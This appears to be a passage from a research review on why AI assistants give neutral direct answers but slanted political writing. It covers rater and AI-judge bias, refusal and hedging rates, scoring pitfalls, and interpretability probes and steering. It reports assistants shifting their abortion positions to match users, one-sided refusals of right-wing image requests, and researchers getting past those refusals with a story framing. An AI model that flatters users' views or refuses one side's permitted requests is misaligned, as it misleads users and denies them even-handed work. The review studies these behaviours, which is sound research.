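Hagendorff's argument plausibly explains the direction of the slant, but it doesn't show that the slant is inevitable. If models lean left because developers leave out some values, developers could add them. Hagendorff accepts that neutrality can be approximated. When thousands of Americans judged models' direct answers, they rated Google's as close to neutral on average, although Google also trains its models to avoid harm.

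People on the right also appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion consider it a serious harm, and supporters of long prison sentences want to prevent harm to future victims. A rule to avoid harm supports the left only after someone has decided which harms count. A balanced article on most political questions is also unlikely to hurt anyone, so a model doesn't have to write a one-sided article to be harmless.

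Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness pushes models left, probably because truthful models accept the scientific consensus. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. Among the topics in the table, the truthfulness models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where there is no comparable consensus, and leaned left much less on climate change. On the death penalty they favoured the right.

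Social norms could have a similar effect if raters choose the answers they think others will approve of, as people often do in surveys. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, found a socially desirable answer to nine of ten questions from a major American election survey. In all nine cases, it was also the more left-leaning answer. For example, they classed more government spending to help with health insurance costs as the desirable answer. The political divide was much weaker on some questions, such as those about drug addiction and gender roles.

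Part of this overlap may come from how the researchers defined a desirable answer. They counted an answer as desirable if people generally present it as inclusive or supportive, which already fits many left-wing policies better than right-wing ones. They also measured models' answers, not raters' judgments of text. Still, the finding suggests that raters needn't be liberal to reward liberal answers. A conservative contractor who wants to keep the job might approve the answer that seems kinder or less likely to offend.

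But social desirability doesn't explain the usual stated-revealed gap. People feel the most pressure to give a respectable answer when someone asks for their opinion directly, so if this pressure were the cause, direct answers should lean further left than articles. That resembles the Swiss study, in which models gave left-wing answers to a questionnaire but voted like centrists in referendums. In the usual gap, the assistant does the opposite, giving a neutral opinion and then writing a slanted article.

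### When the rater is another model

The feedback reflects more than human politics, because language models now supply much of it, including nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides for survey researchers, lists language models among the labellers of training data, alongside crowdworkers, specialists and researchers. It also warns that people who check a model's suggested labels may defer to them, so even labels approved by humans can reflect a model's judgment.

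These judges can misplace the political centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because their leanings differed. The judges graded three control responses on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. On average, they gave the left-leaning response 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. Their scores agreed closely, so averaging them can't remove an error the judges share.

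The test used only one balanced response, and that response may really have leaned left. If it didn't, training might have the opposite effect to the one people expect, because a developer who rewarded responses for scoring close to zero would push the model to the right of a balanced answer. But judges in preference training normally choose the better answer rather than the more neutral one, and a judge can recognise a right-leaning answer without marking it down. The *PoliticsBench* test doesn't show whether AI judges prefer left-leaning articles when quality is equal.

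Political leanings can also pass between models when developers train one model on another's answers. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT's left lean may have spread this way, because many developers fine-tuned their own models on text from ChatGPT. This could help explain why assistants from competing companies lean the same way even though the companies hired different raters. Rozado cautions that his results aren't evidence that companies deliberately introduced a slant.

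### Raters could explain the direction, but the gap needs more

Raters' political views could determine which way the slant leans, though there are other possible sources. Those views could explain the gap between neutral answers and slanted writing only if raters judge the two tasks differently, rewarding neutrality in direct answers but overlooking or preferring a slant in articles.

InstructGPT shows how this could happen. Besides ranking the outputs, OpenAI's raters marked whether each one "expresses opinion" or "expresses moral judgment". A reply endorsing stricter gun laws would clearly count as an opinion, but an article that opened with a school shooting and had one sentence on self-defence might not. The reward model was trained on the rankings, not on these marks, but the marks show what OpenAI asked raters to notice.

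That dataset had plenty of writing tasks. Text generation made up 45.6% of the prompts, compared with 12.4% for open questions. But probably few of the writing prompts were political, and a rater who saw one article at a time would have had trouble noticing a slant that appears only across many articles.

If raters judged articles by a different standard from direct answers, the rater and coverage explanations would combine, because the preference data could include plenty of articles and still never reward balance in them. Researchers could test this by showing the same raters direct answers and articles on gun control, each in a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced version. If liberal raters chose the balanced answer but the left-leaning article, their politics could help create the gap. If they chose the balanced version of both, the gap would have to come from somewhere else.

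## What part do refusals and hedging play?

If raters reward neutrality only when a model openly gives an opinion, the model may learn to decline or hedge when asked for its view, instead of learning a balanced position. Any slant it picked up elsewhere in training would still show in its essays and summaries.

### What developers ask for

Developers want some refusal and hedging. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the model should answer moral questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?" by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". If a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model may refuse by saying it has no opinions on that and offering to present different views, or hedge by calling the topic complex and summarising what supporters and critics think.

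OpenAI's rule for persuasive writing is different. If a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the model should simply write it. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model declines and objects that height limits could prevent growth. The model should even argue that Stalin was a good leader if asked, with a reminder that his regime killed millions.

An assistant can answer a political question neutrally and write a one-sided essay without breaking the rules, as long as the user chose the side. The rules don't allow a slant that nobody asked for. OpenAI says a model must never steer users towards an agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". But it also says the model shouldn't impose an objective viewpoint on creative work, so an unrequested slant might be acceptable in a poem about gun control but not in an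 article.

OpenAI's examples of balance and persuasive writing leave out the case that matters most for the gap, a request like "Write a short article on gun control". In the examples of balance, the user asks a question, and in the examples of persuasive writing, the user names a side or a target. If the training examples follow the same pattern, the model gets little practice at writing balanced articles, although OpenAI may train on a much wider range of requests.

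OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. That makes a reversal on political opinions unlikely, but individual rules could still have changed.

Anthropic sets a similar default for Claude. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), as quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. The word "unsolicited" leaves open what Claude should do when a user asks for its opinion. Anthropic evidently expects Claude to argue for either side on request, because it tests even-handedness with paired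 prompts that call for opposing positions.

Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation.

Timoneda suggests why developers' rules mainly affect direct answers. Anyone can quote a partisan answer as the company's position, and a refusal is just as easy to quote, but differences that show up only when conversations are compared are much harder to notice. He is writing about assistants that treat users differently, but the same reasoning applies to slanted articles.

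### Who gets an answer about abortion

Timoneda measured how often six AI assistants declined to answer across 7,500 conversations in July 2026. The conversations covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. In most of them, a scripted user spent seven messages chatting about the topic and revealing a randomly assigned view. On abortion, the view ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked the question without the earlier chat.

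GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged every answer. They agreed on 93.9% of the classifications, and the main results were the same with either judge alone. An answer that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal, so Timoneda's refusal rates include hedging:

| System | Abortion, no introduction | Abortion, overall | Pizza, no introduction | Pizza, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
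| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 90% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 27% |

Five of the six systems almost never took a position on abortion when given no information about the user, but GPT-5.5 nearly always did. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its first answers averaged 6.79, above the range of 4 to 6 that Timoneda had defined as neutral. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule against taking a stance, although Timoneda used the developer interface, and OpenAI may add other instructions in ChatGPT.

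GPT-5.5 also adapted its position to the user, averaging 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Gemma, Google's open model, refused in all 900 answers. It usually began with a long account of both sides and, when pressed, replied that the question has no objective answer.

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users (48 of 139) and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. These positions were moderate on average, and some that it gave conservatives were liberal. The final question was the same for every user, so if Claude's habit of not taking a position depended only on the question's wording, the rates would have been similar. Something earlier in the conversation must have weakened that habit, but the experiment can't show what.

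### A lean that disappears when the question comes

The most direct evidence for the hedging explanation comes from the assistants' replies before the user asked a question. The user first made four statements about abortion, and Timoneda had the judges score the replies on the same scale, with 5 meaning the reply took no side. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, while Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Yet both systems took no position in about three-quarters of their answers to the direct question.

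Gemma's replies to strongly liberal users averaged 6.04, 6.54 and 7.03 for the first three statements and returned to 5.05 for the fourth. When the user then asked for a verdict, Gemma refused. The subject and the user hadn't changed, so the model's restraint seems to depend partly on whether the user asks for one.

DeepSeek and Mistral, though, leaned towards whichever side the user was on, which looks more like agreeing with the user than promoting a fixed political position. Claude stayed at the midpoint for the first three statements, so it doesn't fit the pattern well. The analysis was also exploratory and covered only abortion.

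Replying to someone's views is still closer to conversation than to writing, and Timoneda didn't ask the assistants for essays. He could have tested the stated-revealed gap directly by following each refusal with a request for an article on whether abortion should be legal.

### Politics, or opinions in general?

All six systems adapted to the user's taste in pizza. For example, Claude's answers scored an average of 4.5 for users who disliked pineapple and 8.2 for those who liked it, where 10 is strongly in favour. Timoneda concludes that the systems are clearly able to take a side, so their restraint on politics is a policy that applies only to some topics.

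This is convincing for Claude and Grok, which both refused most questions about abortion and almost none about pizza. It is less clear for the three open models, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral, which usually declined to take a position even on pizza when the user hadn't mentioned a preference. They may have learned to avoid giving opinions on any topic, but to do so less often when the user has stated a view they can agree with.

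The figures for the open models are rough because the judges often disagreed about these answers, and Timoneda excluded those cases. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate of 6% implies that its 90% is based on only about ten usable answers, while Gemma's 97% is based on more. Even so, Gemma refused on abortion no matter how much the user had said, but refused far less often on pizza once the user had stated a view, so politics seems to be a separate reason for refusing.

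The other topics show that a political subject alone isn't enough to trigger a refusal. On climate change, five systems took a position essentially every time. Gemma did too, except with sceptical users, when it took one only about half the time. No system declined to condemn Nazism. OpenAI's rules similarly require straightforward answers where the evidence is strong or there is no moral ambiguity.

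Assistants don't treat all contested subjects alike. DeepSeek took no position in most of its answers on abortion but usually took one on Catalan independence. Claude refused 96% of the time on Catalan independence, and strongly unionist users were no more likely to get an answer than anyone else. If developers or raters concentrate on American controversies, a model could easily learn to hedge on abortion and not on a Spanish dispute, but Claude's result shows that this doesn't always happen.

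### How scoring can make a model look neutral

Many researchers who want a single score for a model count each refusal as 5, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a model refuses eight questions out of ten, and its answers to the other two each score 2. Its average is (8 × 5 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 4.4, which looks nearly neutral, but the answers alone average 2, which is a clear lean.

More generally, if the model answers a share s of the questions and its answers average a, then:

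average with refusals at 5 = 5 + s × (a − 5)

A model's apparent lean is proportional to the share of questions it answers. A model that answers one question in five appears a fifth as slanted as its answers are. If training raised its refusal rate from 80% to 90%, its apparent lean would halve even if its positions stayed the same.

How a researcher treats refusals can even reverse the stated-revealed gap. Suppose the same model's essays average 3.5, which is 1.5 points from the midpoint of 5. If the researcher scores refusals as 5, the model's direct answers are only 0.6 points from the midpoint, so the essays look more slanted. Dropping the refusals puts the direct answers 3 points from the midpoint, and the essays then look less slanted.

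Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok shows that similar averages can hide large differences in how models answer. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. But when Grok 3 did take a position, it usually took the user's side, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer sided with liberals. Its answers to strong liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how far the user had pressed it, and its answers to strong conservatives averaged 0.83. The overall averages hid much of this change because they included refusals, and because Grok 3's positions on opposite sides cancelled out.

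Dropping refusals creates a different problem, because the questions a model answers, or the users it answers, may be unrepresentative. In the invented example, the eight missing answers could have averaged anything from 0 to 10, so the average over all ten could be anywhere from 0.4 to 8.4. Timoneda checked how much this matters by giving each refusal whichever extreme score would most weaken or strengthen his results. Even with the scores that most weakened them, GPT-5.5 still adapted to its users on abortion. For the systems that usually refused, the data were compatible with strong movement in either direction.

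A both-sides answer also differs from a refusal. Raters can check whether an account of the arguments for and against gun control gives each side equal weight, and if it does, the midpoint is a fair score. A reply that only declines contains nothing to grade. Timoneda groups the two because neither takes a position, and he objects to scoring them as centrist because declining to judge isn't the same as holding a moderate view. His audit therefore can't detect a slant inside a both-sides answer. The stricter scoring in the rerun of The Washington Post's test revealed such a slant in GPT-5.5's answers.

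The safest approach is to report how often a model takes a position, which positions it takes, and how evenly it presents the two sides when it takes none. Essays have no equivalent of a refusal rate unless the model declines to write them, so only the last measure allows a fair comparison between a hedged answer and an essay.

### Refusing to write for one side

Refusals can also be slanted. Suppose 100 users ask for an article in favour of stricter gun laws and 100 ask for one against them. A model writes all 100 articles in favour but refuses 40 of the requests for articles against. If the articles are equally well argued, a judge who grades only the finished ones will find no difference in quality, even though 62.5% of them support stricter laws.

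In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) found similar refusals in image generation. They asked GPT-4 to illustrate themes from a Pew survey, such as government size and racial equality, each from an average, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. GPT-4 wrote a description for each image and passed it to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The system refused to produce some of the right-wing images, citing concerns about misinformation and bias, but refused none of the left-wing ones.

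The refusals could have been justified. To see what the images would have contained, the researchers got around the refusals by asking for the image as part of a story. Neither the stories nor the images contained anything obviously offensive, which suggests that the model was reacting to the request rather than to what it would have produced. But a fictional frame could also lead to a milder image than the original request.

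When Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 for paragraphs on the same themes, its "average" paragraph was more similar to its left-wing one on most themes, but more similar to its right-wing one on American military supremacy. The one-sided refusals therefore accompanied a left lean in much of the writing, but they did not explain it.

The results apply to GPT-4, and evidence on newer models suggests that outright refusals of one side are uncommon in text. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 couldn't have scored so well on Anthropic's paired requests if they had often written for one side and refused the other. Grok 4.3 did much worse, but a low score can also come from responses of unequal quality. These scores don't cover images, so they don't show whether image generators still refuse more right-wing requests than left-wing ones.

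Models still partially refuse some requests, as GPT-5.5's unequal criticisms of Christianity and Islam showed. A test that only records whether the model produced text would count both requests as fulfilled. Unequal caveats are also harder for users to notice than an outright refusal, because they still get something that looks like an answer.

The audit of abortion answers found that refusal rates also varied with the user's politics. Claude answered strongly conservative users more often than others, while GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral were more likely to refuse conservatives than liberals. The difference was largest for Mistral, at about 6 percentage points for each step on the five-step scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

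### Neutral answers without neutral positions

If the hedging explanation is right, a lean should reappear when a model stops hedging, whereas the coverage explanation predicts positions near the middle. When the assistants took positions on abortion, Mistral's were liberal for every group of users, averaging between 6.65 and 8.35, DeepSeek's were liberal for everyone except strong conservatives, and Grok's favoured restrictions. All three looked close to neutral when refusals were scored as 5, as the hedging explanation predicts. Claude's positions stayed moderate, which fits the coverage explanation better. But these results come from the minority of cases in which a model eventually took a position, usually after the user had revealed a view, so they may not represent what the models would write by default.

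Motoki and colleagues avoided refusals in a different way, by asking GPT-4 to answer a political questionnaire as an average American and telling it that the answers wouldn't count as its own opinions. They then compared its answers to 19 questions with those of left-wing Americans in the Pew survey. The slope relating the two sets of answers was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for real average Americans, so GPT-4 placed the average American further left than the survey did. The difference is uncertain with so few questions, and it could come from GPT-4 misjudging the public rather than from its own lean. Still, its answers leaned left once the prompt no longer asked for its own opinion.

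Hedging is a good explanation for many neutral answers, but it doesn't explain the direction of the slant in writing. A model that hedged on opinion questions and had no lean would write balanced articles. One-sided refusals can add to a slant, though tests of recent models suggest that unequal caveats matter more than outright refusals. The lean has to come from another source, such as the training text or the raters.

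Models can also stay balanced when they aren't asked for an opinion. Tam's assistant model did so when it completed sentences, as did GPT-4o-mini when it wrote about the ethics of abortion. Some political subjects seem to trigger balance whatever the task. If so, the gap should be widest on issues that models treat as controversial only when asked for an opinion, and narrowest on issues, like abortion, that they treat as controversial in every task.

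GPT-5.5 is an exception to this account, at least on abortion. It took positions in over 90% of its answers, so there was little neutrality for hedging to explain. Without an introduction, its answers leaned liberal.

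## What does post-training change inside the model?

When an assistant declines to take sides on abortion, post-training may have removed the base model's partisan positions, or it may only have stopped the assistant from expressing them. Both would produce the same neutral answer, but researchers can tell them apart by comparing the internal activations of the base model and the assistant. Tam made this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B in *The Neutral Mask*. She concludes that post-training leaves partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

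### Probes, features and steering

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and at each one it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that predicts something about a text from this list. It multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Researchers find the weights by giving the model labelled texts and choosing the weights that best separate the labels. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. The score would be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the labels were political parties, a positive score might mean Republican and a negative one Democratic. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along it.

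Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, checked whether such probes find patterns where none exist. They asked three assistants to write statements as 552 American politicians, and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The best predictions correlated with the real records at about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the records among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

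A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model is writing and seeing whether the text changes. In the three-number example, adding 1 to the first number raises the score by 0.3, whatever the hidden state was before.

One direction can mix several concepts, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into smaller parts:

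hidden state ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Tam's autoencoder has 32,768 features and uses only 64 of them for any one text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then steer the model by changing how active the feature is. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a case in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's features aren't guaranteed to be a complete list.

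### A partisan direction

The direction in *The Neutral Mask* comes from Tam's earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant version of Llama and trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. She scored each probe by roughly the chance that it would rank a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes at the first few layers scored little better than that. The score passed 0.92 at layer 14. At layer 18, which she used for her later experiments, it was 0.935 on tweets not used to train the probe.

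Other studies also find political information around the middle of the network. The best probes in Kim and colleagues' study were mostly in layers 10 to 20 of 32, and steering the later layers had almost no effect. When *Persona Perspectives* (2026) asked models to adopt liberal or conservative viewpoints, the distinctive representations formed after the halfway point. In the race experiments, by contrast, replacing activations worked best in early layers.

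When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. She infers that the model represents more about partisanship than its answers show. But the two figures measure different things. The probe had learned from labelled tweets, while the model answered without any training on them. The probe could also use any difference between the parties' tweets, including their subjects and format.

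### The same prompts before and after post-training

For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam wrote 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences, about political issues, history, science and everyday matters. She gave them to both versions of Llama, recorded a hidden state at layer 18 for each prompt, and scored that state with the probe.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
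| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Sometimes active | Never active |

The base model's highest score was for "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", about a conservative think tank, and its lowest was for "The ACLU fights for...", about a civil liberties group. It continued both sentences in the organisation's own voice, while the assistant described each organisation from the outside and listed its positions. The Heritage Foundation prompt accounts for over a quarter of the variance in the base model's scores, but without it the scores would still be nearly three times as spread out as the assistant's.

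It is less clear whether the narrower range reflects politics. Tam warns against treating the base model's scores as a measure of partisanship, because the probe came from the assistant. The Heritage Foundation prompt, an unfinished sentence, scored about 12 standard deviations above the average tweet by a Republican politician (mean 0.080, standard deviation 0.097). A gap that large is unlikely to reflect partisanship alone, which supports her warning.

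The assistant's scores are also hard to interpret. They average 0.169, which is further to the Republican side than the average for Republican tweets, yet Tam found the assistant's text neutral on all 84 prompts. Using the autoencoder, she traced 0.114 of the 0.169 to the constant b, 0.041 to active features and the rest to error.

Tam attributes the constant to where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. But Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so the average of all tweets must lie between those figures, well below 0.114. Unless she adjusted the tweet scores first, the constant must also reflect something else.

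Her explanation of the active features is more convincing. Nearly 80% of their contribution comes from one feature, which responds to numbered lists, sub-points and cited statistics on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets she used to describe the feature's partisan split. So the assistant scores as slightly Republican partly because it writes in a formal, structured style. Using a similar format for most prompts could also have narrowed the range of its scores.

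### Are the policy features gone?

Tam identified five features with recognisable political content: attacks on Joe Biden, progressive legislation, Republican opposition, crime and inflation, and social justice. All five had zero activation in the assistant on every prompt.

The features for attacks on Biden and for social justice weren't very active in the base model either. The first was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt. The second was active on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam doesn't list either feature as active on "Medicare for All would...", which the base model completed by predicting disaster for the American people. If the base model can write partisan text without these features, their absence from the assistant can't fully explain why the assistant is neutral.

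A policy feature recorded as zero could still have been weakly active in the assistant, because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 most active features and sets all the others to zero. Tam also recorded only one hidden state per prompt, so a feature that was at zero then could have become active later, while the assistant was writing.

The format of the prompts could matter even more. Assistants normally receive prompts with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Tam doesn't say whether she used these markers. If she used them only for the assistant, she may have recorded its hidden state at the same marker every time, which could make different prompts look alike.

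In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that 40% of the features specific to the assistant were active mainly on such markers. They also found that a common method for comparing two models made many features look unique to the assistant even though the base model represented the same concepts through other features. Tam used a different method, so this exact error may not apply, but her result could have a similar cause if the assistant represents the five policy concepts through other features.

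### Pushing on single features

Tam's steering experiment is better evidence because it tests whether the features affect the text. Using 12 prompts, she steered both models along two policy features, three style-related features and the full probe direction.

Each push changed the two models' partisan scores by the same amount. The shifts had to be equal, for the same reason that adding 1 to the first number in the earlier example always raises the score by 0.3. Tam takes them as evidence that the assistant's representations still move even though its text doesn't, but we can only tell whether the two models respond differently by comparing their text.

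One prompt, about diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, was "DEI programs in the federal government are...". Without steering, the base model completed it with "not only a good idea, they are the law". Steering with the feature for attacks on Biden made it call the programmes "a joke", and steering with the progressive feature made it call them a moral imperative. Under either kind of steering, the assistant described what the programmes are designed to do.

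The first push is the more convincing demonstration because it reversed the base model's position. The progressive push left the base model's position on DEI much the same, and on abortion the model began with "a right, not a privilege" with or without it. Tam reports that the contrast between the two models held across prompts, but she gives examples rather than ratings of how slanted each text was.

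The assistant's descriptions of DEI also differed. It wrote about respecting the differences of all employees under the first push, and about "historical and systemic barriers" that hold back marginalised groups under the progressive one. Tam calls this a subtle change of framing and counts both texts as non-partisan, but this kind of framing can slant an article. A single pair of outputs could differ by chance, so someone would need to grade many of them to find out whether the features still influence the assistant's wording.

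### Pushing along the whole direction

The assistant's text did change in Tam's earlier paper, where she pushed the model along the whole partisan direction on 150 prompts. When she pushed it left, it completed "Medicare for All would..." by describing a fairer and more effective health system. When she pushed it right, it quoted a Republican congressman calling the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers", though she couldn't trace the quotation to him. The pushes also changed the answers to some prompts that weren't about policy. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its car recommendations barely changed.

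Post-training therefore can't have fully disconnected the partisan direction from the assistant's output. Tam acknowledges this in *The Neutral Mask*, describing the assistant's neutrality as both real and fragile. The results may differ partly because of the size of the push. In that paper, a push along the whole direction changed the partisan score by 12, while a push of the same nominal strength along the feature for attacks on Biden changed it by only 1.46.

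The prompt format may also have differed. In the earlier paper, the assistant's text often read like a web page, with bylines and references to podcasts, while in *The Neutral Mask* it read like a chatbot's reply. If the earlier prompts didn't look like a conversation, they may not have triggered the assistant's usual tendency to present both sides.

The whole direction wasn't a precise control either. When the model wrote about expanding the Supreme Court, pushing it left produced criticism of the idea, and pushing it right produced a defense of its constitutionality. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral, since the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later layers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also found political bias represented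 across layers rather than in one place.

Single features can affect an assistant in other settings. When Anthropic turned up a feature for opposition to abortion in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model chose 50% more anti-abortion answers to multiple-choice questions. Turning up a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced them by 47%. The anti-abortion feature also changed answers about immigration, and by more than a feature about immigration did.

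Kim and colleagues steered three models as they wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and the statements generally moved in the intended direction. Without steering, all three models' statements leaned liberal on average. But the researchers started each statement with "I believe that", which made it hard for the models to decline.

These results may differ because political directions affect an assistant's text mainly when it can't easily hedge. Claude had to choose an option, and the statements had to continue from "I believe that", whereas Tam's unfinished sentences let the assistant set out both sides. But the studies also used different models and different strengths of push, which could also explain the results. To test the hedging explanation, researchers would have to apply the same push to one model in formats that do and don't allow hedging.

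### Does other research support a disconnection?

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, studied the same Llama assistant and offers a different explanation. When Kabir steered Llama and Google's Gemma 2 9B towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them, while Llama mostly refused more often. Gemma also had 7.3 times as many features active on an average political statement. When Kabir removed 71 political features from Gemma, it began refusing too. Kabir concludes that Llama refuses because it lacks the representations it would need to argue from a conservative viewpoint. If so, some of its restraint comes from a missing ability rather than a disconnected one.

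The base version of Llama seemed to have that ability, since it predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. Post-training may have weakened it, much as the one-sided training in Dierking and colleagues' experiments left models less able to recognise the other side's answer. Kabir's autoencoder for Llama also learned its features from the base model, so it may have missed some of the assistant's features. Removing 71 features could simply have damaged Gemma. Kabir notes that some of Gemma's failures came from not following instructions rather than from refusing.

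A better way to compare two versions of a model is to find the direction separately in each. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with the same pair of Llama models, though not for politics. The models stored facts in nearly the same places before and after post-training, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests was different.

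This fits the idea that post-training keeps much of what a model represents and changes how it responds. But a political direction might not behave like the one for truth. Training separate political probes on the base model and the assistant, using the same prompt format for both, would address the main weakness of *The Neutral Mask*.

Studies of models' answers suggest that post-training may change which positions a model takes, in addition to causing disconnection. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three base models were near the centre on survey questions, while their assistant versions were close to strong Democrats.

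Tam's results could also be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. Political features differ between companies' models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared a Llama model with a Qwen model and found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for Chinese government control only in Qwen. Meta trained the assistant version of Llama over several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a step that selects the best of several answers, so comparing the first and last versions can't show which step produced the neutrality.

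### Neutral text and neutral representations

Tam separates neutral output, meaning text that doesn't favour a side, from neutral representations, meaning activations that don't distinguish between the sides. She found that the output was neutral but the representations were not, and her title compares the output to a mask.

A model needs to represent partisanship to be balanced. If its activations didn't distinguish a Republican argument from a Democratic one, it couldn't present the best case for each or detect that an article had left one out. Finding a partisan direction in an assistant's activations is therefore not evidence of a hidden opinion. The direction would be a problem only if it slanted the text without being asked to.

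*The Neutral Mask* doesn't show that the disconnection explains the stated-revealed gap. The assistant's text was neutral on every prompt, but none of the prompts was a request for an article. If the disconnection were complete in every task, articles would be neutral too, and there would be no gap. To explain the gap, the disconnection would have to be stronger for prompts that invite an opinion than for writing requests.

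Minder and colleagues found a feature that might contribute to the gap between neutral answers and slanted writing. It was specific to Gemma's assistant version and responded to questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" The researchers didn't test political questions, but a feature like this could respond to "What is your view of gun control?" and not to "Write a short article on gun control". If it also triggered the usual disclaimer, the model would hedge when asked for its view but not when writing the article.

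They also found that the base model and the assistant differed over three times as much in the first few tokens of a reply as over the whole reply. Post-training might therefore affect an article's opening more than the rest of it. But the difference would also shrink if a balanced opening led both models to continue in a balanced way, so the finding doesn't show that long articles drift back towards the base model's positions.

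An essay in Kim and colleagues' study shows what such a drift might look like. Mistral 7B's assistant version set out the arguments on each side of the abortion debate, then added that the right to choose is "a fundamental human right" and that every woman should have access to safe and legal abortion. The researchers can use their probe to score such an essay word by word, which could show where a slant begins. They present the scores as examples and didn't compare them with scores for a base model or for the assistant's direct answers on abortion.

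## Can training close the gap?

Developers could close the gap either by making a model's articles as balanced as its answers to opinion questions, or by letting its answers show the leaning that its articles already have. Most work so far aims for balanced articles.

### Rewarding balance and substance together

Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training to reduce the covert bias that their benchmark measures. They started with Wikipedia's list of about a thousand controversial issues and had a language model select roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in Western politics. From these topics they made 500 prompts for each of two rewards.

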